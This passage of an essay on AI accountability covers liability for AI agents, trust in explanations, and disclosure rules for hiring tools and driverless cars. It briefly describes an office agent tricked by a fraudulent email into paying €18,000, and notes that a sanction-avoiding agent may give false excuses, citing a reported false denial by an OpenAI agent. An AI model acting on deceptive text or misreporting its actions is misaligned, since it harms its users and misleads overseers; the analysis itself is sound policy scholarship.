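In most cases a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can limit this defence. The test is based on all available knowledge, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. But a company would try this defence when a neural network fails in a strange way, and some of the responsibility gap could reappear in such cases.

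The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes and data that they use even partly for those purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If a credit-scoring program wrongly refuses someone a loan, they cannot use the directive to claim for the cost of borrowing elsewhere.

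The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped the applicant. It covered fault-based claims, including those against companies that use AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National laws on negligence, contracts and discrimination remain available, but without that presumption she may have to prove the link between the bank's conduct and the program's decision.

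### Who answers for an AI agent

Several companies may control parts of the same AI agent. Suppose a start-up builds an office agent on another firm's model, and a wholesaler uses the agent to pay suppliers. An employee tells it to pay the overdue invoices. A fraudster has sent an email with false bank details for one supplier, and the agent pays the fraudster €18,000.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should have to explain |
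|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds to deceptive text | How it tested the model against such attacks |
| Start-up | The agent's tools and safeguards | Why the agent could change bank details without a check |
| Wholesaler | The agent's access and spending limit | Why the agent could pay €18,000 unsupervised |
| Employee | The instruction and any approval | What she knew when she gave them |

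The EU's AI Act divides duties in a similar way but does not allocate the loss. The model developer must tell the start-up about the model's capabilities and limits. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use. If they did, the start-up would have to design the system for human oversight, and the wholesaler would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and keep the logs. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss either, because only natural persons can claim under it and the loss is purely financial. The outcome will depend mainly on the contracts, in which software suppliers often limit their liability.

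The supplier's position is simpler. It has not been paid, and the wholesaler normally still owes it €18,000. The wholesaler cannot expect to avoid this debt by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

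AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, applies a similar principle more broadly. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the harm or that others share the fault.

When an agent harms people outside the arrangement, the best rule would resemble Britain's for car insurance. The company that deployed the agent would compensate them first, then recover what it could from the developers. Victims can identify that company most easily, and it chose what the agent was allowed to do. But this would be unfair to a small business that could not find out why the agent failed, so suppliers should also have to give it the relevant logs and test results.

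The employee is the most likely crumple zone. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla that a driver should approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, which would leave the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen. An approval button in an office agent can likewise make the employee responsible for the agent's choices. An employee who has to approve 200 payments a day and spends ten seconds on each will click for 33 minutes and probably miss one altered account number. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to allocate responsibility in advance, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and guard against excessive trust in automation. An organisation could sensibly require a phone call to the supplier whenever bank details change and let routine payments through without approval.

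### Can an agent give an account of itself?

Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give and demand accounts. They say such an agent would need to recognise when it may owe an explanation, decide what information to keep, and use the answers it receives to change how it works.

In the invoice example, the paying agent might ask the agent that manages supplier records why it accepted the new bank details. If that agent had relied on an email, the paying agent could refuse such changes in future until someone had confirmed them by phone. Cranefield and Oren see this kind of learning, along with control, as a major purpose of accountability. An agent designed to avoid sanctions would put more effort into the tasks it had to answer for, and if it failed, it could point to circumstances beyond its control.

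Research shows that people who expect to be held to account can become overcautious. Some researchers expect rational software agents to avoid this problem, unless designers build human biases into them. This is too optimistic for agents built on language models, which learn from human writing. If an agent's goal becomes avoiding sanctions, it may achieve that as well by giving a good excuse as by doing good work. The agent's account of its actions may then be false, like the denial that OpenAI reported from one of its agents, so whoever receives the account needs separate records to check it against.

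A more basic objection is that a program with no money or licence to lose cannot be held to account. If the wholesaler deletes the agent, the wholesaler bears the loss. Cranefield and Oren can reply that consequences include more than punishment. Another agent could restrict the first agent's permissions, send it a new plan or stop relying on it, and any of these might prevent the next false payment.

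That is a good reason to build such agents, but they are no substitute for an answerable company. Restricting an agent's permissions is closer to repairing a car's brakes than to suspending its manufacturer's authorisation, and it works only if the people in charge have given someone the power to do it. The supplier may benefit from an agent that can explain exactly how its €18,000 went to a fraudster, but it still has to seek payment from the wholesaler.

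## Whether disclosure leads to well-placed trust

An AI agent that explains its mistakes well may regain its users' trust even if it keeps making them. Disclosure helps users only if they then rely on systems that work and reject those that don't. Experiments often show that information about a system changes how much people trust it, but much less often show that it helps them judge when to trust it.

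### What people say they want to know

Much research on trust in AI concerns explanations of how a system reached a decision. *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from answerability, which stresses dialogue with the people a system affects. The project team later held four focus groups with members of the public and professionals, on systems in health, finance and the public sector, and published the results in 2025.

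Answerability helped in some contexts but not all. To find a system trustworthy, people often needed answers about future conduct and about how the organisation's values had shaped the system. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether the bank will stop using her postcode, and whether it built the program mainly to cut losses or to treat applicants fairly. She cannot learn either from an accurate list of the factors behind her refusal.

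The public and the professionals also disagreed about what counts as harm. This could distort incident reporting, because a company is unlikely to report something it doesn't consider harmful. The study found a significant lack of clarity about what British regulators expected, so even a willing organisation might not know which questions it had to answer.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six British workshops about "careful and competent" driving, held in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Afterwards, the 84 participants chose the one kind of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe.

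| Most trusted information | People |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audits | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as collisions and injuries | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

People could pick only one answer, so the low count for explanations doesn't mean they saw no use in them. Rural non-drivers considered it essential to hear in plain language how a car would handle unusual situations. But participants wanted someone without a commercial interest to do the checking, and they said they distrusted information straight from manufacturers.

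Workshop participants also wanted as much data as possible, while admitting that they might not look at all of it. This can be reasonable, because someone who will never open a crash file can still take comfort from knowing that researchers and journalists may. But that comfort is justified only if somebody does open the file, and the workshops suggest that making data available builds trust whether or not anyone looks at it.

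In a January 2026 survey of 2,228 American adults, 89% favoured compulsory incident reports. According to Consumer Reports, the question was about reports to regulators, not to the public.

### What surveys and workshops cannot show

Respondents can agree that companies should report collisions without giving anything up. Their answers don't show how much delay or expense they would accept in return for reporting, or whether they would avoid a company that reported badly.

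Focus groups and workshops show the range of people's concerns and the reasons behind them, but not how common each concern is. The Department for Transport says its participants were not a representative sample.

Participants' opinions also changed a great deal during a single workshop. Beforehand, 38% considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and afterwards 73% did. Facilitators had shown them a graph that placed careful and competent drivers well above the average. The department acknowledges that this comparison may have won more support than the phrase would have alone. The higher figure therefore measures the response to a careful presentation with an expert on hand, which most of the public will never attend.

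Few people have any experience of driverless cars. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that about one in fourteen had ridden in one. People are also poorly informed about the dangers of human driving. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of a British sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023, and that the average guess was less than half the official figure. Anyone who underestimates the harm done by human drivers will hold driverless cars to too high a standard.

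What people say they want may also differ from what they do. At a workshop of 22 experts described in *Workshop Report* (McGarry, 2021), one participant remarked that "nobody reads the terms and conditions", and predicted that many people would accept a drone that delivered within an hour even if it took all their data. This was one person's opinion, and most of the experts worked at universities. But it is a good reason to look at experiments in which researchers give people information and observe what they decide.

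### Right advice and wrong advice

Trust is well placed if a person relies on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. A researcher who counts only how often people follow the system's advice cannot tell whether those people's trust is well placed, because the count combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

Suppose that a loan officer reviews 200 recommendations from a program, and that half of them are wrong. The figures are invented.

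| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 100 | 50 | 65 |
| All recommendations followed | 120 | 150 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 50 = 120 | 85 + 35 = 120 |

The explanations raise the officer's reliance on the program from 60% to 75%, and she would probably report more trust on a questionnaire. Her decisions are no better, because she accepts 15 more bad recommendations as well as 15 more good ones.

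The same change in behaviour looks like progress if the program is usually right. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, and let the explanations raise reliance by *d* on right and wrong ones alike. The share of correct decisions then changes by

*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*

With *d* at 15 percentage points, the officer's accuracy rises by 7.5 points if the program is right 75% of the time, stays the same at 50% and falls by 7.5 points at 25%. She is no better at spotting a bad recommendation in any of these cases. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers can therefore mistake persuasion for understanding.

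### Explanations often persuade more than they inform

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations.

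Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Correct decisions rose by 2.9 percentage points, mostly because the advice was usually right. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same changes would have raised correct decisions by about 1 percentage point.

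Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They followed right advice more often than those who saw a single verdict, but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%). Mishra and colleagues found that people treated agreement between the verdicts as a sign of accuracy, although the listings had been selected so that it wasn't one. Agreement between two sources is usually informative, but both verdicts came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict didn't change people's decisions.

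An explanation that makes users more compliant still helps them if the system is known to be better than they are. A participant who had followed every piece of advice would have been right 75% of the time, whereas the group with the most information was right 66.9% of the time. But the explanation doesn't establish that the system is better, so somebody has to do that first.

Other experiments found the same weakness. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to a right suggestion 76.7% of the time and to a wrong one 73.3% of the time. In a small experiment on a difficult task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing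 the AI's answer and 48.8% after reading its explanation. Their confidence rose although the explanation had not made them more accurate.

Expertise gives only limited protection against misplaced trust. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) reports interviews with 11 data scientists and a survey of 197 about tools that display how a model uses its data. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts meant. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Today's AI models are very different, but these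 failures came largely from people's limited attention and understanding, which a better model does not fix.

Explanations can help under some conditions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which they improved people's decisions about what to delegate by making it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from their own. A loan officer could use such an explanation to find where her reasoning differs from the program's, and then check that point.

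It also matters whether people can check what a system tells them. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) let participants consult both the AI's explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used the explanation more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are weak and neither shows causation, but they suggest that some distrust is useful if the system lets people check the evidence. A bank's program could, for example, link to the record of the missed payment instead of explaining further why missed payments matter.

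### What the meta-analyses measure

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. Squared, this means that explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. The relationship is real but small, so regulators are unlikely to win the public's trust through explanations alone.

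Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the trust was deserved, since a persuasive explanation that led people to trust a bad system would strengthen the correlation. Atf and Lewis discuss a distinction between "trust enforcement", which uses selected data to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. Higher trust scores on the questionnaires would count as success in either case.

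Studies of decision-making provide less support for explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people performed better with help from AI, but adding an explanation to the AI's answer brought no further improvement. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Robots and driverless cars

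People can judge a robot partly by watching it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) draws on a 2021 meta-analysis of 69 studies and 7,769 participants, in which the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. This is encouraging because trust ought to depend on performance.

Judging a system from personal experience works less well for rare and serious failures. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and estimates 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, a passenger who takes 100 rides of five miles each has a 99.97% chance of avoiding an injury crash in Waymo's cars and a 99.8% chance with human drivers. If she completes the rides without an injury crash, she has therefore learned almost nothing about which is safer. She has to rely on somebody who has counted the crashes of a whole fleet.

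Explanations inside the car may mislead passengers about how well it drives. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested 232 people in a driving simulation. The car drove identically throughout, but people rated its driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors. Their inference was wrong but understandable, since a car that announces it is stopping for a cyclist who isn't there may have faulty sensors. The error is weaker evidence of a driving problem if separate software writes the explanations and has no part in steering. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which covers the same experiment, adds that people's comfort in relying on the car was middling to low even when every explanation was accurate.

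In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator, where a car that sometimes misidentified objects explained its actions aloud. Specific explanations exposed errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, which made passengers more anxious. Vague explanations hid all the errors, but passengers felt no safer with them than with specific explanations that exposed only a few.

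Whether their anxiety was well placed depends on the error. A passenger has little reason to worry if the car mistakes a van for a bus, but good reason if it mistakes a child for a shadow. Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the needs of different audiences, much as the IEEE standard sets separate grades for each. An engineer needs to know about every error. A passenger who can't take the wheel has less use for a running commentary, but to decide whether to ride again, she needs to know how often the car makes serious mistakes.

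Explanations can also restore trust after a disappointment. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help for 30 seconds. Half saw only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first, which was true in both versions. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to below 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without. The groups differed much less on a longer questionnaire they filled in before and after the game, where trust fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without.

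The recovered trust was well placed because the robot had a good reason. But the players had no way to check that reason, and a robot with a false excuse might have regained as much trust. Webb and colleagues tested whether an explanation repairs trust, but not whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) does report that after three failures, none of the strategies tested fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity. It seems reasonable for people to trust a robot less when it keeps failing.

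### When admitting the use of AI costs trust

Disclosure can lower trust even when nothing has gone wrong. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. The evidence comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

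Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory, and when people were told beforehand that AI was in use. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to people seeing the use of AI as a less legitimate way to do the work. Keeping quiet is risky, however, because trust fell even further when the use of AI was exposed later than when it was disclosed. The researchers do not know whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

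These experiments concern trust in a person who uses AI, so they apply more to an adviser who sends a client an AI-written report than to a robotaxi with no driver. The result may also depend on how people disclose their use of AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) studied readers of AI-assisted news and found that not every disclosure reduced their trust, although their wish for more detail could conflict with their trust in the article.

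A loss of trust is not in itself a good objection to the EU's disclosure duties, because the loss may be warranted. A client who learns that AI wrote her adviser's report ought to trust it less if it is worse than she had assumed. But if the report is just as good, the notice makes her judgement less accurate, even though it is true. A bare notice does not let her tell which is the case, so she has to fall back on her general opinion of AI. She could judge the report better if the adviser also told her who had checked it and how often such reports had turned out to be wrong.

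### O'Neill's argument for trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks that people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and not others, rather than simply to trust more.

On her account, sensible trust is also specific. In one of her examples, a parent might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. The survey question "Do you trust AI?" therefore has no sensible answer. A person may have good reason to trust a robotaxi in Phoenix on a dry afternoon and no reason to trust it on an icy road in Stirling.

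O'Neill concludes that an organisation should try to be trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and then give people usable evidence that it is. She doubts that transparency does this. Publishing information reduces secrecy, but she thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and a company can publish a great deal and still mislead its readers. People place trust well by asking questions and testing the answers. The focus groups wanted something close to this, and its absence explains why so many of the experiments had disappointing results, since their participants could read an explanation but could not question it.

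One objection is that hardly anyone has time for such inquiries. A pedestrian cannot question every company whose cars pass her, so she has to trust a certifier, and then she needs evidence that the certifier is trustworthy. O'Neill recognised this problem and warned that a chain of guarantees is useless unless it ends with somebody people have reason to trust. Independent audits, which the workshop participants preferred, reduce the problem without solving it, because it is easier to judge whether one agency is independent and competent than to judge the software of a dozen companies.

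Governments may also object that they need trust as well as trustworthiness, because safe cars can't prevent injuries if nobody will ride in them. That is true, and O'Neill's approach doesn't rule out persuasion. But it requires the evidence to come first, because an advertisement that makes people comfortable with driverless cars in general would also help the company with the least safe cars.

### What people ask for and what they get

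Current rules match the public's wishes unevenly.

| What people ask for | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Independent certification | Outside assessment of driverless cars in the EU; self-certification by American carmakers and, from December 2027, by most providers of credit-scoring programs |
| Reports of dangerous incidents to regulators | Crashes but not near misses in the US; specified events under the new UN rules |
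| Open data on real-world safety | Monthly American crash files without mileage; no public database under UN or EU rules |
| Clear explanations | A right under EU law for people subject to some automated decisions, which the AI Act will widen |
| Answers about future conduct | Notice of planned changes, but only to businesses that use high-risk systems |
| Answers about the values built into a system | Some relevant facts in the provider's technical file, which the public cannot read |

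European law gives people notices and explanations, the kinds of disclosure whose effect on judgement is most doubtful. It also provides the independent checks on driverless cars that workshop participants valued most. But people who see only a certificate have to trust the authority that issued it, and a published summary of the safety case would give them a reason for that trust.

Britain's draft principles do not include explainability, although the UK government reports that respondents to its call for evidence named transparent decision-making among the qualities that matter specifically for automated vehicles.

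The largest gap, which the focus groups identified, is that no rule in the table entitles a patient or a borrower to ask what an organisation will do next, or what it was trying to achieve when it chose the system. An organisation could easily answer such questions with good intentions, such as "We are committed to fairness", which give a refused borrower nothing to check. A bank could instead undertake to stop using postcodes by 1 March, name the auditor who will confirm it, and promise to reassess everyone it had refused if it missed the date. The borrower could then find out in March whether the bank had deserved her trust.

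## Whether disclosure changes how companies behave

Publishing information changes a company's conduct mainly through the people who deal with the company or through somebody with power over it. For example, a bank that announces it will stop using postcodes by 1 March has more reason to do so if customers would leave, or an official would fine it, for breaking its word. Scholars disagree about how often disclosure works in either way, and some of the best evidence comes from restaurant kitchens.

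### Four views of disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure rules on subjects ranging from toxic pollution to company accounts. They concluded that such rules can work if both people and companies respond to the information. People have to see it while they are making a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide, and it has to change what they choose. The company then has to notice the change and improve its product instead of its advertising. A safety rating on a new car's window sticker has a fair chance of prompting these responses, but the same rating in a government database usually doesn't, because few buyers look there.

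In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure nearly always fails at the first step, because people mostly do not read it, or do not understand it, or do not use it. They think simpler forms help little, because a complicated choice stays complicated however short the form is, and every new notice competes with the others for attention. This is a strong argument against notices for consumers, but a weaker one against reports to regulators, insurers and journalists, who read them as part of their job.

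Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), they point out that a system includes the people and institutions around the code, and that exposure achieves little if nobody can act on it. The robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin illustrates both points. Its source code would not have revealed that a remote worker would answer "No", and a reader who had foreseen that answer could not have ordered Waymo to change anything.

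Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. Publishing code does not prove that an agency used it in a particular case, and it can help people cheat, for example by showing taxpayers which returns escape an audit. They propose checking the owner's conduct directly.

### Proving that a rule was followed

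Kroll and colleagues want to establish that a decision-maker fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would favour, and then applied it to everyone. Cryptography makes this possible while the rule stays secret. The bank in the earlier loan example, which refused an applicant who scored 27 when she needed 30, could do it like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank combines its formula *f* with a long random number *r* and puts both through a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short string. It publishes the string, *c* = *H*(*f*, *r*). This is called a commitment. In practice nobody can work backwards from *c* to the formula, and the bank cannot find a different formula that gives the same string.
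2. When the applicant sends her data *x*, the bank returns its decision *y* with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematical evidence that a computer can check without learning the secret behind it. The proof establishes that the bank knows an *f* and an *r* for which *H*(*f*, *r*) = *c* and *f*(*x*) = *y*.
3. She, or a consumer group acting for her, runs the check. If the bank had used a harsher formula for her, it could not have produced a valid proof.

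The random number *r* stops a competitor from guessing formulas and hashing each one until it finds a match. The bank can also show an inspector *r* and the formula *f* in confidence. The inspector can then confirm that they produce the published string, so the bank cannot keep one formula for inspections and another for customers.

The method works for lotteries too. An agency that draws names by computer could rerun the program until a friend won. If it commits in advance to a secret starting number, and later combines it with one that outsiders choose, it can make only one draw.

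A bank can prove that it applied a rule consistently even if the rule is a bad one, such as a formula that penalises certain postcodes. It can also prove that the formula has no postcode field, but another field may serve as a substitute. False data is a harder problem. If a missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, the proof will be valid but the refusal will be wrong. Such proofs also take far more computing than the decision itself, which matters little for a short formula but a great deal for a large neural network. For credit scoring, a proof would still show whether the bank treated an applicant by the same rule as everyone else, which published code cannot show.

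### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with a hygiene grade of A, B or C. The card meets Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions unusually well, since diners see it at the door and can eat elsewhere. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that after the cards appeared, inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants' revenue began to depend on hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. That last finding made the cards a favourite example of successful disclosure.

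Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, added data and concluded that the evidence does not support the first study's finding that grading reduced illness. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before grading began. When it ended, hospital admissions also dropped sharply in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The first study had also left out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella.

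The apparent effect depends heavily on which area is used for comparison. Suppose admissions started at 100 in each area and fell to 70 in Los Angeles, 90 in northern California and 72 in the counties neighbouring Los Angeles (invented figures). Admissions fell by 20 more in Los Angeles than in northern California, but by only 2 more than in the neighbouring counties, which had been through the same outbreak.

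In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion for California as a whole. But they reported that the decline was pronounced relative to central and northern California and statistically insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. This pattern would be expected if the outbreak explained most of the decline. It could also occur if chains with restaurants on both sides of the county line cleaned up all their kitchens, which would make the neighbouring counties a poor comparison.

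The reanalysis does not prove that the cards were useless, because a few outbreaks account for the vast majority of admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that better statistical designs could miss even a substantial effect. There is reasonable evidence that the cards changed what diners and restaurants did, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill as a result. Advocates of disclosure who quote the 20% figure should also say that it is disputed.

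### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary online, and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. It relies on applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers to want fairer tools in response.

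The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, and a lower ratio suggests discrimination but doesn't prove it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

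The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same program and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for New York jobs. The law changed that employer's conduct but gave applicants no information about bias.

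The audits that employers did post are often poor evidence. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one auditor tested a tool on randomly generated applicant scores. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.

Missing data can change the result greatly. Suppose that, in addition to the 200 applicants above, there were 50 who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Using this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same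 mix of race and sex as the rest.

Officials did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

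The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. Employers may therefore take the law more seriously in future.

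Local Law 144 has not shown whether publishing bias audit results changes hiring, because employers published so little. Applicants could seldom find the audits, which supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that disclosure often fails the people it is meant to help. Even where the information was public, the department enforcing the law mostly missed the problems in it. This supports Ananny and Crawford's argument that being able to see information does not mean understanding it.

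### What followed when driverless cars went wrong

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes several clearer cases of driverless car companies changing course.

| What happened | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, after a rounding error shut its software down | A report of the crash | California withdrew the company's permit; Pony.AI corrected the code; a federal recall covered three cars |
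| Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and junctions in August 2023 | Public incidents on the street | Cruise halved its fleet by agreement with the state |
| Cruise cars braked too hard and other drivers ran into them | Complaints to NHTSA | A federal investigation, then a software recall |
| Waymo cars stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 | Residents, emergency dispatchers and the press | Waymo updated its software |

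In each case, someone who could harm the company learned of the fault. The Assembly's account does not mention passengers abandoning a robotaxi service. This suggests that disclosure about driverless cars works mainly through officials and publicity, and much less through consumer choice, which mattered so much in the restaurant example. Pedestrians also cannot choose which company's cars drive down their street.

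Formal reporting was only one source of information about faults. California's Department of Motor Vehicles knew of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news. During the power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved. People could notice these stoppages without a disclosure rule, but faults that don't hold up traffic are easier to miss, so faults in general probably lead to corrections less reliably than in these cases.

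Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it did to just two companies. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 also let it cut a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, or require a person in the car. These smaller sanctions should make reports more useful, because an official who can only suspend or revoke a permit will ignore most of the reports she reads.

### California's disengagement reports

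For years, companies testing automated cars in California had to report annually how many miles they drove and how often and why the system was disengaged. Journalists could divide one number by the other and rank the companies.

Ranking companies by miles per disengagement was close to meaningless. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over, and each company judged what safety required. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times. The other tells its drivers to wait for a clear failure, and they take over 20 times. The second company appears ten times better, with one disengagement per 5,000 miles rather than 500, even though its drivers took more risks.

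Official accounts differ on what the rule requires companies to report. The definition in the Assembly's paper covers failures and safety interventions, while California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the reports as also including routine and precautionary interventions. Companies could therefore differ in what they count.

The DMV has now abolished the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies instead report total miles and three kinds of event. The industry had opposed expanding the old reports and argued for other measures.

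| Event | When it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away | A long stop that ends when the car moves off by itself |
| Hard braking, in testing only | The car slows by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, and loses at least 3 metres per second (11 km/h), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Slower city streets; a car that should have braked and did not |
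| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | A takeover that the company attributes to caution |

The braking measure is a clear improvement, since a computer can apply it to the car's data and an inspector can repeat the calculation. The immobilisation measure is nearly as clear, but many of the stops in the San Francisco power cut might not have counted, because the cars eventually finished their trips. Reports of system failures still depend on the company's judgement. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company decides whether the car malfunctioned or the driver was nervous. The California DMV also dropped a plan to make companies explain the cause of each braking event, saying it would take too much work, though it can ask about particular incidents.

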